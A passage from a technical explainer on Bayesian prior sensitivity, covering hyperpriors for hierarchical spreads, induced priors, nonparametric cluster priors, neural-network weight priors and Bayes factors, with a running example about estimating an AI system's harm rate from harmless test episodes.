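Analysts adopted the inverse-gamma family because it makes computation easy, and the user manual of the BUGS software made ε = 0.001 a common choice. When ε is small, the prior density on σ is roughly proportional to 1/σ, with a cut-off near √ε. The likelihood does not fall to zero at σ = 0, so the posterior concentrates near zero as ε shrinks, even though a small ε looks uninformative. With all eight schools, lowering ε from 0.001 to 0.000001 reduces the posterior median of σ from 0.6 to 0.1. There is no proper limiting posterior, so the results remain sensitive to ε however small it is. Under inverse-gamma(1,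 1), the prior and posterior medians of σ are both about 1.2.

The uniform prior works reasonably well with eight schools but not with three. With three, it gives a 14% posterior probability that σ exceeds 100 points, which Gelman regards as a realistic upper limit on a test scored from 200 to 800. The half-Cauchy prior, which is nearly flat for small σ and falls off slowly beyond its scale, reduces this probability to 0.5%. With only one or two groups, the uniform prior gives an improper posterior.

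Gelman recommended a uniform prior on σ when there are about five or more groups, and a half-Cauchy or similar prior when there are fewer. Polson and Scott (2012), in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter*, also argue that the half-Cauchy should replace the inverse-gamma as the default when the prior has to be proper. A later post on Gelman's blog, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), instead favours a half-normal prior with scale 1. This prior only makes sense after rescaling the data, because on the SAT's own scale it would put 95% of the prior probability on spreads below two points.

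A model with many spreads can also estimate their hyperprior. Gelman analysed an agricultural-style experiment with nine sources of variation, most of them with only four degrees of freedom. Separate uniform priors left very large spreads possible. He then gave all nine spreads a common half-Cauchy prior and estimated its scale from the data, which produced much narrower intervals. The analyst must still choose a prior for that scale, but the scale is informed by nine spreads rather than a few groups.

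### Penalising distance from a simpler model

Simpson, Rue and colleagues develop software that needs default priors, and in *Penalising model component complexity* (2014) they admit that its existing ones were chosen "partly out of the blue". They also criticize copying a prior from an earlier paper, since the earlier author may have designed it for a different problem. They propose instead the penalised-complexity prior, which starts from a simpler base model. For group effects, the base model has σ = 0, which means that groups do not differ.

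The prior then falls off exponentially with distance from the base model, where distance is the square root of twice the relative entropy. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and a base model with a tiny standard deviation σ₀, the relative entropy is approximately σ²/(2σ₀²), so the distance is approximately σ/σ₀, which is proportional to σ. An exponential prior on the distance is therefore an exponential prior on σ.

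The analyst only has to choose U and p in the statement "the probability that σ exceeds U is p", which fixes the rate at −ln(p)/U. In the table, U is 50 points and p is 5%. Raising U from 25 to 100 moves the first school's estimate from 9.7 to 10.8 with eight schools, and from 13.8 to 17.5 with three. A statement about SAT points is much easier to defend than a value of ε, but with three schools the choice of U still matters a good deal.

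Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Some comments about "Penalising model component complexity"*, praise the approach but doubt that it extends far beyond specific models, because notions such as "base model" have no precise mathematical definition. The measure of distance is also open to choice, and *Wasserstein complexity penalization priors* (2023) proposes a different one. In the test with ten environments, the natural base model is a common harm rate, which is the assumption under which the developer's claim passes, so a prior that penalises variation between environments would favour the developer.

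### Which layer to power-scale

In their power-scaling check, Kallioinen and colleagues scale only the hyperprior, and the algebra shows why. Raising a group's Normal(0, σ) prior to the power α gives

Normal(0, σ/√α) × σ^(1 − α) × (a constant)

When the power α is above 1, the first factor narrows the distribution of the group effects for a given σ, so σ has to grow to fit the same effects. The second factor favours smaller values of σ, and it appears once for every group. With 50 groups and α = 2, the product of these second factors is σ⁻⁵⁰, which creates an unintended and extremely strong pull on σ towards zero.

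Scaling the likelihood mimics adding observations within each group rather than adding groups, so a low likelihood sensitivity value for σ does not prove that the data are weak overall.

Kallioinen and colleagues tried the check on 220 observations of 50 children with middle ear infections. The outcome was whether the bacteria that a drug targets were present. Each child had a separate effect on the log-odds, and the researchers varied the prior on the precision of these effects. They considered the first four priors in the table reasonable and the last one unreasonable. The table shows the larger of the model's two drug effects, with its posterior standard deviation in brackets.

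| Prior on the precision | Posterior mean of the precision | Prior value, precision | Drug effect | Prior value, drug effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma(0.01, 0.01) | 0.36 | 0.02 | −1.55 (0.92) | 0.02 |
| Half-normal | 0.44 | 0.01 | −1.48 (0.84) | 0.01 |
| Half-Cauchy | 0.44 | 0.01 | −1.47 (0.85) | 0.00 |
| Gamma(1, 2) | 0.37 | 0.02 | −1.53 (0.88) | 0.01 |
| Gamma(9, 0.5) | 13.8 | 0.10 | −1.14 (0.45) | 0.01 |

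Only the last prior triggers a warning, and only for the precision. The precision's posterior mean of 18 corresponds to a spread between children of about 0.24 on the log-odds scale, compared with about 1.6 under the other priors. The drug effect also changes, although its diagnostic is only 0.01. Under the last prior, the effect is closer to zero, but its standard deviation is half as large. This prior, though the worst, therefore makes the drug look most convincing, raising the probability that the drug reduces the bacteria from 95% to 99% under a normal approximation.

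The diagnostic for the drug effect does not detect this because it scales the Gamma(9, 0.5) prior only slightly, which keeps the spread near 0.27 and hardly changes the drug effect. Replacing the prior with one that allows a spread of 1.6 is a much larger change. Even an analyst who cares only about the drug should refit the model with another hyperprior after a warning about the precision.

### Every direction around a prior

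A gamma prior has two parameters, and an analyst who varies one at a time may miss the combination that changes the posterior most. In *Sensitivity analysis for Bayesian hierarchical models*, Małgorzata Roos and colleagues vary both together. They find all pairs of parameter values whose priors lie at the same small Hellinger distance from the base prior. These pairs form a closed curve around the base values. At 400 points on the curve, they divide the distance between the new and base posteriors by the distance between the priors. They call the set of ratios circular sensitivity and the largest ratio worst-case sensitivity.

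A ratio of 1 means that the posteriors differ as much as the priors do, so the data have not reduced the disagreement. The ratio can also exceed 1. In the running example, varying a and b around the uniform prior Beta(1, 1) gives a worst-case sensitivity of about 1.7, so this method flags a prior that power-scaling cannot change.

For a smooth trend fitted to monthly British road casualties, the worst-case sensitivity of the trend's precision fell from 0.71 with 96 months of data to 0.48 with 192. More data do not always reduce sensitivity this much. In a study of 1,043 leukaemia patients grouped into 24 districts, the effects of sex, age and other patient characteristics had sensitivities below 0.01, but the precision of the district effects had a sensitivity of about 1.1.

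Lip cancer counts from 56 Scottish counties show another cause of prior sensitivity. A model can give each county an independent effect, a spatial effect that resembles its neighbours' effects, or both. Models with either type of effect alone pass the sensitivity check, but the combined model does not. With only independent effects, the sensitivity for their precision was 0.24. Adding spatial effects raised it to nearly 1.6, because both types can explain the same variation and the data cannot determine how much each explains.

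Roos and colleagues vary the prior on one component at a time and keep the prior's family fixed. They acknowledge that a model can be insensitive to each change alone but sensitive to several changes made together.

### How many clusters?

Nonparametric models let the number of parameters grow with the data. A common example sorts observations into clusters without fixing how many there are. Its usual prior, the Dirichlet process, can be built by breaking a stick of length 1. The first break takes a fraction ν₁ for the first cluster, the second takes a fraction ν₂ of what remains, and so on without end:

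share of cluster k = νₖ × (1 − ν₁) × … × (1 − νₖ₋₁)

Each fraction has a Beta(1, c) distribution, where c is the concentration parameter. A small c makes the early pieces large, so a few clusters contain nearly all the observations, while a large c spreads them over many clusters.

Under this prior, the observation that follows i others starts a new cluster with probability c/(c + i). Summing these probabilities over 1,000 observations gives an expected 4.4 clusters for c = 0.5, 7.5 for c = 1 and 27 for c = 5. Few analysts have an opinion about the distribution of νₖ, but choosing one also sets an informative prior on the number of clusters.

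Giordano, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Sensitivity to the Stick-Breaking Prior in Bayesian Nonparametrics*, measured how much this matters on three data sets. They fitted each model by variational Bayes. They then used derivatives and an influence function to predict the effect of changing c or the whole distribution of νₖ, and refitted the models to check the predictions.

The first data set has four measurements of each of 150 iris flowers from three species. As c went from 0.1 to 4, the expected number of clusters under the prior rose from 1.5 to 15, but the expected number in the data stayed close to three. The expected number in 150 new flowers varied more, from 3.0 to 5.6. Even the worst-case change to the stick-breaking distribution, within a fixed limit, had little effect on the expected number in the data. The choice of prior can therefore matter little for describing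 the measured flowers but still strongly affect predictions about new ones.

The second analysis clustered mouse genes by how their activity changed after an influenza infection and estimated the probability that each pair of genes belongs to the same cluster. Varying c so that the prior implied anywhere from 2 to 50 clusters changed these probabilities by at most about 0.03. A change to the prior designed with the influence function had an effect roughly ten times as large. Giordano and colleagues considered even this effect too small to alter any scientific conclusion, and the prior needed to produce it looked unreasonable.

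The third data set contained genetic markers from 155 Taita thrushes, an endangered bird in Kenya. The model estimates what share of each bird's ancestry comes from each of several hidden populations. A few birds caught at Mbololo appeared to have ancestry typical of the Ngangao forest, and vice versa, which suggests past migration. The worst-case prior nearly halved the unexpected ancestry in the Mbololo birds but had less effect on the Ngangao birds, so the evidence of migration into Mbololo depends much more on the prior than the evidence of migration into Ngangao.

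The derivatives were also less reliable here. They exaggerated the sensitivity of a third population's share among birds from Chawia and missed a large jump in one bird's estimated ancestry. Computing them took about a tenth as long as a refit, but each refit took at most 30 seconds, so an analyst with a few alternatives in mind could have run the refits instead. As in the advertising example, the refits used the same variational approximation, so they do not test the exact posterior. *Evaluating Sensitivity to the Stick-Breaking Prior in Bayesian Nonparametrics (Rejoinder)* (Giordano, Liu and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges that other priors and other approximations are natural next questions.

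Collecting more data may not settle the number of clusters. Giordano and colleagues cite proofs by Miller and Harrison that, when the data come from a fixed number of clusters, rare clusters keep the Dirichlet process from converging on that number. They also found that small, rare clusters account for most of the number's sensitivity to the prior.

### Length-scales of unknown curves

A Gaussian process also has unlimited flexibility, governed by a few hyperparameters. The motorcycle model described earlier uses Gaussian processes from the Matérn family. At the smoothness it uses, closely spaced measurements mainly determine the ratio σ²/ρ³, where ρ is the length-scale and σ the standard deviation. Doubling ρ and multiplying σ by about 2.8 leaves this ratio unchanged, so the fit between measurements is almost the same. Far from any measurement, the prediction returns to the prior mean with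 a standard deviation of σ, so the hyperprior matters again.

Such hyperparameters are not always sensitive to their priors. Roos and colleagues replaced the 24 district effects with a Matérn surface fitted to the exact home locations of the 1,043 leukaemia patients. They were surprised that its hyperparameters were not especially sensitive.

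## How can many vague priors add up to a strong assumption?

Analysts usually judge a model's priors one at a time, but priors on the parameters also imply a prior on anything calculated from them, such as a total or a prediction. Statisticians call this an induced prior. When many priors are vague and independent, the induced prior on a function of all the parameters can be very narrow, because high and low values tend to cancel. For example, if 100 unknown quantities have independent uniform priors from 0 to 1, the prior probability that their average lies between 0.44 and 0.56 is about 95%.

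### Stein's example

Charles Stein described the classic case in 1959, and *Overall Objective Priors* (Berger, Bernardo and Sun, 2015) uses it to show what can go wrong with flat priors. Suppose an analyst measures each of m unknown means μ₁, …, μₘ once, with variance 1, and gives each mean a flat prior. The posterior for μᵢ is then normal, centred on the measurement xᵢ with variance 1, which is sensible for any single mean.

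Now suppose the analyst wants the sum of the squared means. The average of a squared quantity equals its squared mean plus its variance, so the posterior mean of μᵢ² is xᵢ² + 1. For the same reason, measurement noise makes xᵢ² equal to μᵢ² + 1 on average. The noise therefore enters twice:

posterior mean of Σμᵢ² = Σxᵢ² + m ≈ (true Σμᵢ²) + 2m

The posterior standard deviation is √(2m + 4Σxᵢ²), which grows only like √m if the average squared mean stays the same. As m increases, the posterior therefore becomes more concentrated, relative to m, around a wrong value.

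*Default Bayesian analysis with global-local shrinkage priors* (Bhadra, Datta and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from Bradley Efron. When 100 means are each measured once and the squared measurements add up to 200, the best unbiased estimate of Σμᵢ² is 100, with a standard deviation of about 25. Flat priors on the means give a posterior mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 32, so the unbiased estimate is more than six posterior standard deviations below the posterior mean.

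The error comes from the induced prior. In 100 dimensions, far more volume lies far from the origin than near it, so flat priors on the means make the prior density of the sum S proportional to S⁴⁹. The density at S = 300 is about 2 × 10²³ times the density at S = 100.

Replacing the flat priors with very wide normal ones hardly helps. A normal prior with mean 0 and variance 300 seems vague about each mean, but 100 of them imply that the sum of the squared means is about 30,000, with a standard deviation of about 4,200. Berger and colleagues consider vague proper priors more dangerous than flat ones. When a flat prior gives an improper posterior, MCMC usually fails to converge and the analyst notices. A vague proper prior hides the problem, and the answer then depends on the variance the analyst happened to choose.

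### Ten causes of harm

The developer in the running example might reasonably analyse harm by cause. Suppose there are ten independent causes, an episode is harmful if at least one of them occurs, and none occurred in 1,000 episodes. Each cause's rate θᵢ has a uniform prior, so its posterior is Beta(1, 1001), and the probability that any particular rate exceeds 0.003 is 0.049.

The total harm rate is 1 − (1 − θ₁) × … × (1 − θ₁₀). If each θᵢ has a Beta(1, 1001) prior, −log(1 − θᵢ) has an exponential distribution with rate 1001, so the sum of ten such terms has a gamma distribution with shape 10 and the same rate. The total harm rate exceeds 0.003 when this sum exceeds −log(0.997), which happens with probability 0.999.

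| Number of causes, each with a uniform prior | P(total harm rate > 0.003) after 1,000 harmless episodes | Harmless episodes needed for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.049 | about 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.198 | 1,580 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 2,100 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 3,050 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 5,230 |

The likelihood is the same in every row because the probability of 1,000 harmless episodes is (1 − total harm rate)¹⁰⁰⁰, however many causes contribute to the total. The whole difference between rows therefore comes from the induced prior. Ten uniform priors give the total harm rate a density that is proportional to its ninth power near zero, as Beta(10, 1) does, so dividing harm into ten causes has almost the same effect as adding nine imagined harmful episodes. Before the test, the ten priors imply that only one episode in 1,024 will be harmless on average, a harm rate at which nobody would deploy the system or test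 it 1,000 times.

The number of causes also depends partly on how a developer groups them, since "software fault" can be listed as one cause or as five. If this choice changes the answer, the analysis needs a different prior.

Giving each cause a Beta(0.1, 1) prior roughly restores the original result. The first parameters of the ten priors then add up to 1, as for a single uniform prior, and the density of the total is nearly flat near zero. After 1,000 harmless episodes, the probability that the total exceeds 0.003 is 0.0495, compared with 0.0494 for one cause with a uniform prior. Beta(0.1, 1) looks much more informative than a uniform prior because it puts half its probability on rates below about 0.001, but with ten causes, each rate has to be that low for the total to have a realistic chance of being low.

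### Predictions that are certain before any data

Logistic regression has the same problem. Suppose a model predicts a yes-or-no outcome from 100 predictors, each standardised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each coefficient has an independent normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 2.5, the scale that Kallioinen and colleagues used as a template in the banknote example. For a typical case, the log-odds of a yes is the sum of 100 coefficients multiplied by their predictor values, so its prior standard deviation is 2.5 × √100 = 25.

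Probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99 correspond to log-odds between −4.6 and 4.6. About 85% of the prior predictions fall outside this range, so the prior implies that most outcomes are nearly certain before any data are observed. With a single predictor, set one standard deviation from its mean, only 7% fall outside it. Reducing the prior standard deviation of each coefficient to 0.25 would lower the share for the 100-predictor model to 7% as well.

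### Entropy

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability over categories. With 1,000 categories, it ranges from 0 bits, when one category has all the probability, to 9.97 bits, when all are equally likely. Biologists and linguists often want to estimate entropy from samples much smaller than the number of categories.

The usual prior is a Dirichlet distribution, which generalises the beta distribution and adds β imagined observations to every category. Nemenman, Shafee and Bialek, in *Entropy and Inference, Revisited*, show that choosing β almost fixes the entropy. For K categories its prior mean, in natural units, is ψ(Kβ + 1) − ψ(β + 1), where ψ is the derivative of the log-gamma function. Their formulas give these values for K = 1,000:

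| β | Prior mean of the entropy | Prior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (uniform) | 9.36 bits | 0.02 bits |
| 0.5 (Jeffreys) | 8.91 bits | 0.04 bits |
| 0.001 (1/K) | 1.44 bits | 0.61 bits |

The standard deviation of the entropy is never much above 0.61 bits, whatever the value of β. The uniform prior treats all distributions as equally likely, but nearly all of them have an entropy close to 9.36 bits. After 100 observations in the same category, the posterior mean entropy would still be 8.9 bits. *Low probability states, data statistics, and entropy estimation* (2022) warns that such estimates also have low variance, and so describes them as certain about incorrect answers.

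### Weights in a neural network

A Bayesian neural network puts a prior on its weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each unit affects the next, and averages predictions over the posterior. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) points out that any prior on the weights induces a prior on the functions the network computes. People rarely have beliefs about individual weights, so they often choose independent normal priors for convenience.

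Suppose a neural network has three hidden layers of 100 units, and each unit outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Every weight has a normal prior with variance 1, and the data are scaled so that the totals in the first layer also have variance 1. Each later total adds 100 terms whose average square is half the previous variance, so the variance grows by a factor of 50 per layer and the output has a standard deviation of about 350. If that output is the log-odds of a yes, about 99% of predicted probabilities are below 0.01 or above 0.99. Reducing the variance of the weights to 1/50 stops this growth, but the analyst is still choosing the prior on functions only indirectly, through the weights.

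Doubts about such priors grew after *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel et al., 2020) reported that the Bayesian posterior, carefully sampled with MCMC, predicted worse than a single set of weights from ordinary training. Cooling the posterior, by raising it to the power 1/T with T well below 1, improved the predictions. This cold posterior effect could come from a poor prior, but a wrong likelihood or inaccurate sampling could also cause it.

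*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) disputed the finding. Using the same image and text models, it obtained better predictions at T = 1 than ordinary training or an ensemble of 50 networks did. It traced the effect mainly to data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of images, and found no effect without augmentation. But augmentation may not fully explain the effect. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) cites work in which the effect persisted under a likelihood designed to handle augmentation properly. It also reports that priors based on the data seemed to weaken the effect in small models and strengthen it in large ones.

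It remains unsettled why lower temperatures help. *Priors Matter* (2025) found that they clearly improved the performance of Bayesian agents that learned to play simple video games, and it connects the effect to misspecified priors. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* still lists competing explanations, including underfitting, exaggerated estimates of the noise in the data, and the network's architecture. An improvement from cooling is therefore weak evidence that the prior on the weights is at fault.

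Cooling is also a risky correction for a safety claim, even if it improves average predictions. The prior in the running example is uniform, so setting T = 0.5 has the same effect as squaring the likelihood, and the developer would be counting every episode twice.

### Putting the prior on the quantity that matters

The most direct remedy is to choose a prior for the target quantity first and then decide how to divide that quantity among the parameters. The developer could put a uniform prior on the total harm rate and a separate prior on each cause's share of it. When no harm occurs in the test, the likelihood depends only on the total rate, so P(θ > 0.003) stays at 0.049 whether the list has one cause or fifty.

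Nemenman and colleagues do something similar for entropy. Since each value of β nearly fixes the entropy, they average over all values of β, weighted so that the prior on the entropy is almost flat. In tests on distributions typical of the prior, with 1,000 categories, this estimator came within about 10% of the true entropy with as few as 30 observations. Estimating the entropy requires much less information than estimating all 1,000 probabilities, and Nemenman and colleagues expect the method to be less reliable for the probabilities.

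In regression, independent priors on the coefficients can imply very implausible values of R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictors explain. With 15 uncorrelated, standardised predictors and coefficients whose prior standard deviation is 2.5 times that of the residuals, R² has a prior median of 0.99 and only a 1% chance of being below 0.97. The R2-D2 prior instead sets a prior on R² first, then uses a Dirichlet distribution to divide the explained variation among the coefficients.

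Kallioinen and colleagues modelled 1960 crime rates in 47 US states using a regression with 15 predictors and an R2-D2 prior. They compared two priors on R², both with a mean of 0.3 but with standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.29.

| Prior on R² | Prior value | Likelihood value | Posterior median of R² | Predictive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(3, 7) | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.42 | −326.7 |
| Beta(0.45, 1.05) | 0.02 | 1.32 | 0.72 | −318.9 |

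The power-scaling diagnostic flags the first prior, which keeps R² well below its value under the second. The predictive score measures how well the model predicts each state when fitted to the others, and higher is better. Kallioinen and colleagues conclude that the first prior harms prediction. The difference of 7.8 between the scores is suggestive, but they report only the standard error of each score (4.4), which does not show how uncertain the difference is. Because the prior is on R² itself, an analyst can at least debate it by asking how well 15 social and economic measurements could plausibly predict crime.

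### Shrinking many parameters together

When an analyst needs to estimate many parameters and several functions of them, a joint shrinkage prior links the parameters so that their overall size can be estimated from the data. The horseshoe prior gives each θᵢ a normal distribution with mean 0 and its own standard deviation λᵢ. The λᵢ have half-Cauchy priors with a common scale τ, which also has a half-Cauchy prior. If most measurements look like noise, τ becomes small and pulls all the estimates towards zero, but the half-Cauchy's heavy tails allow a few λᵢ to stay large.

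Bhadra and colleagues tested this on simulated versions of Stein's problem with 100 true means whose squares sum to 100. They also tried a prior with only the common scale and one with only the individual scales. The last row is for a different target, the largest mean when one measurement is 10 and the other 99 are noise.

| Target and true pattern | Normal, variance 300 | Common scale only | Individual scales only | Horseshoe |
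|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares, one mean of 10 | 278 | 80 | 154 | 97 |
| Sum of squares, four means of 5 | 286 | 86 | 150 | 104 |
| Sum of squares, all means equal to 1 | 309 | 110 | 138 | 92 |
| Largest mean, one measurement of 10 | 9.9 | 4.4 | 9.8 | 9.9 |

The vague normal prior estimates the largest mean well but the sum of squares very badly, so a prior that works for one function of the parameters can fail for another in the same model. A common scale alone corrects most of the error in the sum but shrinks the estimate of the largest mean by more than half. The horseshoe does reasonably well in every row, though it is not the best choice when all the means are equally large, because it assumes that most of them are near zero.

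Gelman and colleagues note that a half-Cauchy prior with scale 1 has such heavy tails that it gives a standard deviation above 50 more than 1% of the time, which is unrealistic for a well-scaled model. The regularised horseshoe limits the effect of such tails by adding a normal-like cap on even the largest coefficients, so the analyst also has to choose where the cap begins.

### One prior for several questions

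Reference priors are meant to avoid such choices. An analyst derives one from the likelihood so that the data influence inferences about a chosen quantity as much as possible. With several parameters, the result depends on which quantity the analyst chooses, so different questions about the same data may need different priors. *Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, III. Marginalization* (2023) describes designing such priors as convoluted and proposes using imprecise probabilities for the quantity of interest instead.

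Berger and colleagues look for a single prior that works acceptably for all the quantities of interest. One of their examples has 1,000 categories but only three observations, two in one category and one in another. The Jeffreys prior adds half an imagined observation to every category, or 500 in total, so the two categories that contain all the data get a combined posterior probability of only 0.8%.

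One way to do better is to choose the Dirichlet prior whose results for each category are closest, on average, to those from that category's own reference prior. The best β is roughly 1 divided by the number of categories. With β = 0.001, the two observed categories get probabilities of about 0.5 and 0.25. The Beta(0.1, 1) priors for the ten causes follow the same rule, since the imagined observations add up to one in both cases.

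But β = 0.001, the prior in the last row of the entropy table, puts the entropy near 1.4 bits, so it would be a poor choice for estimating the entropy of a nearly even distribution. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2015) accept in *Rejoinder to Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun* that probably no overall prior can be optimal for everything, and that the most one can ask may be that it is reasonable for the quantities of interest.

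### Why separate checks miss the problem

Suppose the developer tests the ten-cause analysis by changing one prior at a time. Switching one cause's prior from uniform to Beta(0.1, 1) lowers the probability that the total exceeds 0.003 from 0.999 to 0.997. The developer would get the same result for each of the other nine causes and could conclude that the priors hardly matter, but switching all ten lowers the probability to 0.0495. Power-scaling all the priors together would not reveal this sensitivity either, because it leaves uniform priors unchanged.

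Gelman and colleagues illustrate this with regression coefficients that have independent normal priors with variance 1. Each prior seems to imply only that a coefficient is probably between −2 and 2, but together they put the coefficients close to the surface of a sphere. Gelman and colleagues give its radius as 1, but for p coefficients with unit variance it should be about √p. With 100 coefficients, the distance from zero averages about 10, with a standard deviation of only 0.7.

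They argue more generally that nobody can judge a prior without knowing the likelihood it will be paired with. This seems to conflict with the idea that a prior describes knowledge from before the data. They answer that every prior is an approximation, and the likelihood determines which of its inaccuracies matter. Stein's example supports this. If the analyst measured each of the 100 means 100 times instead of once, the error in the sum of squares would fall from about 200 to about 2, and the same flat priors would be much less harmful.

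The likelihood also gives some parameters their meaning. A prior standard deviation of 2.5 for a logistic coefficient is hard to judge until the model converts it into probabilities. Gelman and colleagues therefore recommend simulating data from the prior and checking whether the results look realistic. This check would show that the ten uniform priors imply a system that causes harm in almost every episode.

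However, the simulation shows the problem only if the developer looks at the total. In the simulated counts for each separate cause, every number from 0 to 1,000 would be equally common, so the priors would still look vague. The total harm rate is defined without a likelihood, so here the developer could also find the problem by calculating the rate's induced prior directly.

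## Why do model probabilities depend on priors that hardly affect estimates?

Two vague priors can give the same estimate of a parameter but opposite answers about whether the model containing it is true. This happens because analysts compare models by their marginal likelihoods, which average the likelihood over the prior. The Bayes factor is one model's marginal likelihood divided by another's. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, give the updating rule:

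posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

A wide prior covers many parameter values that fit the data badly, and these lower the model's average likelihood over the prior. The posterior gives those values almost no weight, so they hardly affect the estimate.

### The Lindley–Bartlett effect

Suppose the mean of some measurements is 2.5 standard errors from zero (z = 2.5). The null model fixes the true mean μ at zero. The alternative gives μ a normal prior with mean 0 and a variance v times the sampling variance of the mean, s². Under the null, the observed mean has a normal distribution with variance s². Under the alternative, uncertainty about μ adds to the sampling error, so the variance is (1 + v)s². Dividing the second density by the first at the observed mean gives

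Bayes factor against the null = exp[(z²/2) × v/(1 + v)] ÷ √(1 + v)

As v grows, the exponential levels off at 22.8, but the denominator keeps growing. The last column of the table assumes equal prior probabilities for the two models.

| Prior standard deviation, in standard errors | Bayes factor | Posterior mean under the alternative, in standard errors | Posterior probability of the alternative |
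|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 to 1 against the null | 1.25 | 0.77 |
| 2.3 | 5.5 to 1 against | 2.10 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 2.2 to 1 against | 2.48 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 4.4 to 1 for the null | 2.50 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 44 to 1 for | 2.50 | 0.02 |

Widening the prior from 10 to 100 standard errors moves the posterior mean by only 0.025 standard errors, but it changes the Bayes factor by a factor of 9.7, switching it from favouring the alternative to favouring the null. No normal prior centred on zero gives stronger evidence against the null than the 5.5 to 1 in the second row.

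*The Bayesian Way* (2025) attributes this effect to Bartlett and notes that the Bayes factor against the null tends to zero as the prior variance grows, whatever the data. Lindley's version keeps the prior fixed and lets the sample grow while z stays the same. The formula covers both, because v rises 100-fold if the prior is 10 times as wide or the sample is 100 times as large. A z of 2.5 has a p-value of 0.012 at any sample size, so a classical test at the 5% level always rejects the null, while the Bayes factor increasingly favours it as the sample grows. *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022) calls this divergence irreconcilable. Replacing the exact zero with a narrow interval doesn't materially change the result, according to *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013).

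### Why more data do not remove the factor

O'Hagan (1995), in *Fractional Bayes Factors for Model Comparison*, explains the persistence with a large-sample approximation. For a model with p parameters and n observations, the marginal likelihood is approximately

(highest likelihood) × (prior density at the best-fitting value) × (a term that shrinks like n^(−p/2) and does not involve the prior)

A large sample supports only a narrow range of parameter values, and the prior's height hardly varies across that range. The prior therefore has little effect on the posterior, which depends only on the prior's relative heights, but the marginal likelihood depends on its actual height there. A normal prior that is ten times as wide is a tenth as high near its centre, so it lowers the marginal likelihood tenfold in any large sample. O'Hagan compares this to a conservation law, in which more data only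 move sensitivity to the prior from the estimates to the comparison between models.

A factor of ten matters less if μ differs from zero, because the evidence against the null then grows exponentially with n and soon outweighs the factor. If μ is zero, the evidence for the null grows only like √n, so offsetting a factor of ten takes 100 times as many observations.

The problem is worse for improper priors, such as a uniform prior over the whole number line. The height of such a prior is an arbitrary constant, which cancels from the posterior but not from the Bayes factor. Spiegelhalter and Smith proposed choosing the constant by imagining the smallest possible experiment and setting its Bayes factor to 1. O'Hagan applies this method to a regression with one predictor and finds that it can make either model certain, whatever the actual data, depending on whether the imagined predictor value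 is very large or very small.

### When the model that predicts harm has the wider prior

Suppose the developer in the running example considers two models. In the safeguard model, a filter blocks every harmful action, so the harm rate is exactly zero. In the hazard model, the harm rate θ can be above zero. The developer gives each model a prior probability of 50%, then averages their predictions, weighted by the models' posterior probabilities. This is called Bayesian model averaging.

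The safeguard model gives 1,000 harmless episodes a probability of 1. The hazard model's marginal likelihood depends on its prior for θ.

| Prior on θ in the hazard model | P(θ > 0.003) in the hazard model | Marginal likelihood | Posterior probability of the hazard model | Averaged chance of any harm in the next 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.049 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
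| Uniform from 0 to 0.01 | 0.049 | 0.1 | 9.1% | 4.5% |

Within the hazard model, the two priors give practically the same posterior, and both put the chance of harm in the next 1,000 episodes at 50%. But the chance averaged over the models differs by a factor of about 90. A developer who requires it to be below 1% would deploy the system under the first prior but not under the second. The first prior looks far more pessimistic, with a mean harm rate of 50% instead of 0.5%, but it gives the lower averaged chance because the test results are strong evidence against a hazard model that predicted so much harm.

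Further harmless episodes do not change the hundredfold ratio between the two marginal likelihoods. A single harmful episode would rule out the safeguard model, and the width of the prior would then hardly matter. Until then, a sensitivity check that examines only the posterior within each model will miss the prior's effect on the model probabilities.

### Following a Bayes factor across many priors

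Importance reweighting from the first prior in the table to the second gives nearly every draw from the hazard model's posterior a weight of 100. The usual formula normalizes the weights, which cancels this common factor, so the estimates barely change. But normalization also discards the ratio of the two marginal likelihoods, which is the average of the original weights if both prior densities are properly normalized.

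Hu and McEwen (2026), in *Efficient prior sensitivity analysis for Bayesian model comparison*, estimate the marginal likelihood from reweighted draws. Their January 2026 method relies on the identity

1 ÷ (marginal likelihood) = posterior average of φ(θ) ÷ (likelihood × prior)

which holds for any normalized density φ that is zero wherever the posterior is. The estimate is stable only if φ has thinner tails than the posterior, so they train a neural network to produce a suitable φ. For each new prior, they resample the existing draws in proportion to their weights and apply the identity again. They retrain φ if the effective sample size falls below 95% of the number of draws, and refit the model if the Pareto k statistic exceeds 0.7.

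In a test with ten parameters and known answers, the estimate failed only for the narrowest prior, which was more informative than the data. In a second test, with a curved two-parameter likelihood, it failed only for the prior that conflicted most with the data. The k statistic flagged both failures.

Hu and McEwen then applied the method to a cosmological model with an unknown ratio r, which compares two kinds of ripple in the early universe. The original prior was uniform in log₁₀ r from −10 to 0.

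| New prior | Log marginal likelihood, refit | Log marginal likelihood, resampled |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform in log₁₀ r from −5 to 0 | −1432.98 ± 0.02 | −1432.94 ± 0.06 |
| Uniform in r from 0 to 1 | −1435.57 ± 0.02 | −1435.43 ± 0.33 |

The original value was −1432.75, so switching to a prior uniform in r makes the model about 17 times less probable relative to any fixed rival. Resampling took 10 to 30 minutes on one processor core, while each refit took over 1,000 core-hours. Resampling therefore needed about 3,000 times less computation for one prior and 6,000 times less for the other.

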